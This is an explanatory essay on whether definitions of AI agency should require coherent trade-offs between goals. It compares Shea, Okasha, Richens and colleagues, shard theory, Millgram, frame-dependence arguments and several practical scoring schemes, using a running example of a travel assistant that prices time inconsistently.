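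Maximum entropy goal-directedness could serve as a test across contexts if an observer scored the contexts together. The travel assistant that always buys the cheap ticket on Mondays and the fast one on Tuesdays scores 0.69 for wanting low prices on Mondays alone, and 0.69 for wanting speed on Tuesdays alone. But no single utility function over price and travel time predicts both days better than a coin toss, so its score for the two days together is 0. The gap between the separate scores and the joint one measures how much the goal seems to change with the day. The observer would first have to sort both days' lists the same way, because the order of the tickets alone can produce such a gap.

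## Whether a definition of agency should require coherent goals

Most definitions of an AI agent ignore inconsistency like that of the travel assistant, which prioritizes low prices on Mondays and speed on Tuesdays. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks they should consider it, arguing in a paper accepted for publication in August 2025 that part of being an agent is having some unity of purpose among the goals one pursues.

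### Outcomes and represented goals

Shea calls a system outcome-directed if, judging by its behaviour alone, it tends to bring about a particular outcome. He reserves the term goal-directed for a system whose behaviour is partly determined by real internal states that represent the goal. This is a narrower sense of goal-directedness than the one MacDermott and colleagues measured.

An animal's behaviour can be directed at an outcome without the animal having a plan. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* make detours round obstacles to reach prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. The spiders first scan the terrain, as if planning a route, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule, choosing a direction by whether there are horizontal lines in view.

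Rats seem to do more than act from habit. In a test that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing that food. If the rat stops pressing, the action depended on whether it still wanted the food, but if it keeps pressing, the action is a habit.

Accounts based on behaviour already require some coherence. On Dennett's intentional stance, for example, we can attribute goals to a system only if there is a pattern in its behaviour. Accounts based on internal representations do not require coherence. The travel assistant could have one internal state that represents a low fare and another that represents an early arrival, with each guiding its choices on different days. Both states would represent goals even if the assistant never weighed one against the other. Shea concludes that anyone who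 defines agency by internal representations should also require coherence, but he takes no side on which kind of account is better.

Shah's construction showed, though, that accounts based on behaviour can count any behaviour as coherent unless the observer limits in advance what the goals can be about.

### Why complicated agents need more coherence

*Representation and Agency*, a summary that Shea published in April 2026, describes a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. The guest holds back because the friends would disapprove of gorging. Someone who sacrificed respect to get food at one moment, and food to gain respect the next, could end up with little of either, however well they calculated the best action each time. Shea calls such behaviour self-undermining. He deliberately defines coherence loosely, requiring only that an agent trade off its goals in a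 relatively stable way.

Shea also argues that the risk of a system's actions undermining each other grows as its machinery for choosing them becomes more complex. A thermostat has only one target, so it has no goals to reconcile. A system with ten goals has 45 pairs that could conflict, and if it settles each pair separately, the results may be inconsistent. More sophisticated machinery helps somewhat, since a system that plans ahead can detect that one step would spoil another. But he thinks the need for coherence mechanisms still increases, and that engineers will have to provide them through design or training.

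Several mechanisms could do this for the travel assistant:

- A common scale. The assistant stores one price for an hour and uses it in every task. With ten goals, ten weights on a common scale would settle all 45 trade-offs.
- A plan. Once the assistant has booked a trip around an early arrival, it chooses later parts of the trip to fit.
- A memory of what it has turned down. The assistant can then follow Thornley's rule and never take anything worse.

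Only the common scale makes the assistant weigh money and time the same way in every context. The other two mechanisms can stop it from undoing its own work even if its weights vary. Shea's argument about self-undermining action therefore supports having some such mechanism, but it does not show that an agent needs the same weights in every context.

Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often substantially incoherent. On his view, systems become more agentive as their mechanisms for coherence become more sophisticated. If agency increased with coherence alone, a thermostat would be more of an agent than a person, much as simple creatures were rated more coherent than people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. Shea's view avoids this result because a person has far more goals to reconcile than a thermostat does, and has some means of reconciling them.

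One could object that coherence makes an agent more successful without making it more of an agent, just as someone who plays chess badly is still playing chess. Shea includes coherence because a system without fairly stable trade-offs is less able to achieve any of its goals. This argument is persuasive when the goals compete for the same money or time, but weaker when a system's tasks hardly affect one another, because having different priorities in each then does it little harm.

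### Unity of purpose in evolution

Shea points out that biologists rely on a similar requirement when they treat an evolved organism as a rational agent. A biologist may explain that female rats kill malformed offspring because they don't want to waste resources on young that will not survive. The biologist is treating the behaviour's evolutionary function as if it were the rat's goal, and doesn't have to believe that the rat thinks this.

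According to Okasha, this way of talking makes sense only if the organism has unity of purpose. People have it when their goals fit together, or at least do not clearly conflict, and their actions tend to further those goals. Small lapses are common, but if there are too many, nobody can say what the person believes or wants. For an evolved organism, the corresponding requirement is that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports that an earlier book by Okasha treats organisms, rather than genes or groups, as the main biological agents for this reason.

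An organism's traits do not always serve the same goal. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, as the parasite needs. Most of each animal's traits serve its own survival and reproduction, but one serves the X chromosome or the parasite instead.

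Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread by natural selection, and a biologist could explain why. But it would make no sense to say that the mouse was trying to leave surviving offspring when she killed those pups.

In all three cases, a biologist can still describe what each trait does, because each has its own function, but can describe the animal as an agent only if its traits work together. Shea makes a similar point about AI, that identifying representations of individual goals does not show that the whole system has any unity.

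Organisms are mostly unified because they evolved ways to suppress internal conflict. Fair meiosis gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so neither can easily spread by excluding the other. Many species inherit mitochondria from only one parent, so rival lines do not compete inside the same body. Programmed cell death removes damaged cells that might otherwise multiply and harm the body.

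The analogy is incomplete because fitness gives biologists an independent standard for whether a trait works against the organism, and there is no such standard for AI systems. The reward used in training may differ from what the finished system pursues, and its developers, owners and users may all want different things from it. An observer therefore has to decide which goals are the assistant's own before concluding that it works against itself.

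### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a bounded agent without requiring its goals to be coherent. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a particular state of the world or several states in order, and chooses its actions based on that goal and what has happened so far. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

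A bounded agent has a maximum failure rate δ, between 0 and 1, and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and they cite research finding that current AI agents violate them. Their condition resembles the guarantee in Camara's trilemma, where a chooser who gave up those axioms could be sure of a fixed share of the best possible payoff.

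They prove that any such agent must have learned a model of its world. Their proof covers a finite world that the agent can fully observe, where the odds never change and every state is reachable from every other. Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. For n greater than 1, an observer who has only the agent's policy can estimate p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

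Suppose p is 0.9 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.045. If it can handle only 11, the error can be as large as 0.14.

The method gives the agent goals of the form "achieve A or achieve B", where it cannot do both. A competent agent will usually pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choices over many such goals reveal the probabilities. This fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

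Their result suggests a different answer to Shea. A general agent needs some unity in its picture of the world, which it can use to pursue whatever goal it receives. The definition also requires some coherence in how the agent pursues each goal. A robot that kept switching between the repair and the search for an engineer before finishing either would fail too often.

But the definition does not cover coherence between goals, because it scores the agent on one goal at a time. The robot could unlock a door for one goal and lock it again for the next without lowering its score. The definition also leaves out most trade-offs, because the agent either achieves a goal or fails. "Spend a reasonable amount to save time" first has to become something like "arrive by noon for under $100", and whoever sets that target has already decided how to weigh money against time. The definition suits an assistant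 that carries out instructions, but it excludes a wolf or a chess program, which pursues a few goals of its own and would fail at most others.

### Motives that depend on the context

The post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that AI safety research lost ground by concentrating on agents with one fixed utility function. It argues that people and animals do not have one, and that AI systems that learn are unlikely to have one either. *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* informally defines strong coherence as having terminal goals that cannot change. More formally, a strongly coherent system chooses, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world.

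The alternative in these posts comes from shard theory, an account of how values form through learning. A shard is an influence on decisions that was learned from similar past rewards, and it becomes more active in situations like those where the rewards occurred. A man who learned thrift in supermarkets and generosity in restaurants might compare the prices of tinned tomatoes and buy dinner for the whole table on the same day. No fixed amount that he would pay for his friends' pleasure explains both choices.

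Supporters of the theory expect such agents to reduce conflict between their motives. If the man runs out of money every month, he may limit what he spends at restaurants so that his two motives conflict less. He doesn't need a single rule for trading tomatoes against dinners, and he may not want one, because adopting it would mean giving up some of what he now cares about. Critics reply that an agent able to redesign itself would see that its competing motives were making it lose things it wanted, and would work out a compromise much like a utility function. Supporters answer that the strength of each motive depends on the context, so no fixed set of weights could represent the compromise. Wentworth and Lorell have a similar dispute with Petersen about whether agents would close the gaps in their preferences. Experiments have not settled either dispute.

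Shard theory is compatible with much of Shea's proposal. A spending limit is a coherence mechanism that reduces self-undermining action. The two differ on stable trade-offs, because shard theory treats weights that change with the context as normal in an agent that learns. However, shard theory has to predict where the weights will change, or it only redescribes behaviour. A researcher who knew which situations a system had met in training could test this by predicting which new situations would make the system thrifty and which would make it generous.

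### Staying on course

The philosopher Elijah Millgram rejects defining agency by an ideal and treating real agents as defective versions of it. He notes that almost nobody meets the conditions for having a utility function, so telling people to maximise their expected utility doesn't give them a definite instruction. In *Bounded Agency* (2019), he proposes studying limited agents on their own terms.

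For Millgram, their central feature is determination, which means staying on course despite disturbances. If someone kicks a ball across a car park towards her car, wind or playing children may stop it. If she walks there herself, she leans into the wind, goes round the children and makes sure a distracted driver has seen her. Good reasons to do something else can also be disturbances. One of Millgram's friends has decided to keep a day a week free for gardening and running, but every week there is a reason to give it up, such as an injured colleague or a broken hard drive.

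An agent stays with its "mission", which doesn't have to be a fixed goal. A politician who wants to go on serving voters and party, a task that is never complete, may have to replace particular goals, and even principles, as circumstances change.

Millgram describes several ways of organising an agent, each of which breaks down somewhere:

| What drives the agent | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|
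| Desires | A social climber has nothing to aim for after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy |
| Plans | Someone very poor, or living in a failed state, meets too many surprises to carry a plan through |
| Feedback about how well things are going | A drug acts directly on the feeling of things going well, and the agent becomes addicted |

People also change how they decide when they change roles. A researcher explores uncertain territory, but may later become a dean and, like other middle managers, look for ways to improve a set of measurements. Millgram does not think this flexibility points to an ideal agent that could adapt to any environment, because every real agent can manage only some of these changes.

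On this view, steady priorities help an agent in some environments and hurt it in others. An incorruptible official gets things done in an honest institution but achieves little in one where colleagues help only those who return favours. A definition that counted keeping the same priorities everywhere towards agency would favour one kind of agent in one kind of environment.

Millgram's agent still needs unity over time, because an official who advanced a mission every morning and undermined it every afternoon would have no determination. He and Shea both count self-undermining action against agency, but Millgram more readily allows an agent's goals and priorities to change. The drawback is that a mission can be vague. For example, almost anything a politician does could count as serving the voters.

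### Whether the answer depends on the observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of agency with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach that goal. The paper argues that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. Together, these choices make up a frame of reference.

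When a person feels their way with a stick, the agent could be the person alone or the person together with the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A fixed rule that links each situation to an action adapts in the sense that the action depends on the situation, but the rule itself never changes. Even whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

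Whether a system meets Shea's coherence requirement can depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Trhlik and colleagues found that a language model's preferences shift when its instructions change from writing an essay to writing a vlog. If the boundary includes only the model, there is one agent with shifting preferences. If it also includes the instructions, there could be two agents, one that writes essays and one that writes vlogs, each with a stable preference ranking.

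Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* by complicating MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. If both directions lead to the same black hole and the mouse's supposed goal is to reach it, random movement achieves the goal perfectly, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how the observer builds the model. If a second mouse is after the same cheese, a mouse that moves away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

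Even a mouse's simple goal of eating cheese leaves open whether the mouse wants a particular piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat now or could wait until tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property that a test can detect. A test can measure only how well a formal model fits the system. They think researchers who look for goals in a model's internal states also have to decide how finely to describe those goals.

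These arguments show that an observer has to make choices, but not that all choices are equally good. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet everyone who measures it from the platform gets the same answer. Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame for agency. They suggest predictive power as one possible guide, following Dennett. By that standard, the essayist and the vlogger are worth separating if doing so improves predictions about new essays and vlogs.

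Someone who defines agency by internal representations could reply that the assistant's internal mechanism determines whether it is one agent or several. If the assistant stores a single price for an hour and uses it in every task, an observer who splits the assistant into one agent per task has missed a real feature of how it works. Finding that price still involves deciding which internal variables to examine, but if changing it altered the assistant's behavior in several tasks at once, that would be good evidence that the division was wrong.

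### Practical scoring schemes

People who have to regulate or test AI agents cannot wait for this debate to be settled. Most of their schemes rate systems on several dimensions, as Shea recommends, but few include how consistently a system weighs its goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses autonomy, impact on the environment, complexity of goals and generality. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also collected seven definitions of AI agents from computer science, and only one mentions consistency, describing systems whose actions "consistently contribute towards achieving goals".

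Trade-offs appear under complexity of goals. A search drone, for example, has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. To reach the second-highest level of complexity, an agent must be able to balance and sequence many subgoals. A drone could do this well on every flight but give saving energy twice as much weight over forest as over water, and this inconsistency would not change its rating.

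*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a collection of measures, covers coherence in three places. One is under the heading of interaction with the environment, where it lists tests of whether an agent behaves the same way across runs. For example, an agent that handles refunds might confirm a return, restock the item and pay the customer on one run, but only pay the customer on another.

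They also include "temporal coherence", which means staying logically consistent across memory, context and intent. One proposed measure represents the system's internal state as a list of numbers and calculates its distance from a reference state. A growing distance is a sign of drift, though it could also grow because the system had changed subject. The same proposal describes anchors that pull the meaning of a concept back to its baseline when new input shifts it. Such anchors would be a coherence mechanism, but for the meanings of concepts rather than priorities.

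The closest match to Shea's proposal in the collection is a pair of scores for purpose and coherence. They come from Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*:

| Score | Purpose | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only reacts | Contradictory reasoning |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easily redirected | Partly coherent |
| 2 | Keeps a goal within one context or for a short time | Mostly coherent, with breakdowns |
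| 3 | Keeps a goal despite distractions | Coherent in complex tasks |
| 4 | Has lasting policies that carry over between contexts | Reasons consistently across contexts |

Evaluators also score foresight, initiative and persistence over time from 0 to 4, then average all five scores. An average of 3.0 puts a system on level 3, and 3.6 puts it on level 4, the highest. Higher levels call for closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested the scheme on real systems, and they describe the thresholds as provisional.

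The scheme averages its scores, so it does not require coherence. A system that scores 4 on everything else and 0 on coherence averages 3.2, which puts it on level 3. Averaging also means that a system that loses its coherence moves down a level and receives less oversight, even though contradictory behaviour can make a capable system harder to supervise. Chiappetta and Mahari partly avoid this problem by recommending safeguards for particular combinations of scores as well as for the overall level.

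The coherence score also mixes three different things: whether a system's actions suit its aims, whether its reasoning contains contradictions, and whether its explanations match what it does. The models that Freedman and Toni tested would score lower because they often named the wrong reason for a choice, even though they traded drug safety against efficacy at a fairly steady rate.

### One assistant under rival definitions

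Suppose the travel assistant becomes competent at everything the office asks of it. It finds every option, meets every deadline and always pays the lowest price for a given speed. But it values an hour at $20 when it books trains and at $60 when it books taxis.

Ann has to visit a site far from the station. The fast train costs $80 more than the slow one and saves three hours, or about $27 per hour saved, so the assistant books the slow train. A taxi from the station costs $90 more than the bus and saves two hours, or $45 per hour saved, so the assistant books the taxi. With the fast train and the bus, Ann would have arrived an hour earlier and the office would have spent $10 less.

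| Approach | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|
| Shea | An agent, but less of one than if it coordinated the two bookings |
| Richens and colleagues | Fully qualifies if it does well on every goal it receives |
| Shard theory | An ordinary agent, with a reason to fix the conflict on Ann's trip |
| Millgram | An agent if it gets Ann to the site despite cancellations and distractions |
| Abel and colleagues | One inconsistent agent or two consistent ones, depending on the boundary |
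| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The same profile as an assistant with one price for an hour |

On Chiappetta and Mahari's scheme, evaluators might give an assistant that prices an hour differently in different contexts 3 for both purpose and coherence, while an assistant that always uses the same price would get 4 for each. If both got 3 for everything else, their averages would be 3.0 and 3.4, and they would be on the same level.

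An observer has to check that an hour of travel is the same loss to the office in both tasks before calling the assistant inconsistent. If Ann can work on neither the train nor the bus, the waste is real. But if she can work on the train and not on the bus, the office may lose more from an hour on the bus. The two prices could then follow from a single goal, and the apparent waste would disappear once the office counted hours of lost work instead of hours of travel.

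Shea's definition helps predict how an agent will make trade-offs in a new kind of task, which most of the others do not. Suppose the office now asks the assistant to send parcels. Its record of competence suggests that it will find a good courier for any given price and speed, but doesn't show whether it will pay $40 to have a parcel arrive an hour sooner. An observer could work that out by knowing that the assistant puts the same price on an hour saved in every task, but would have to guess if they knew only that it uses $20 for trains and $60 for taxis.

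The difference matters less if the office sets a budget and a deadline for each parcel, and more as it leaves the trade-off between time and money to the assistant. To test for a shared mechanism, the office could tell the assistant that it has been undervaluing Ann's time when booking trains, then check whether its parcel choices change. If the assistant starts paying more for faster couriers too, both tasks probably share a mechanism for weighing time against money. If only its train bookings change, the office will have to correct it one task at a time.
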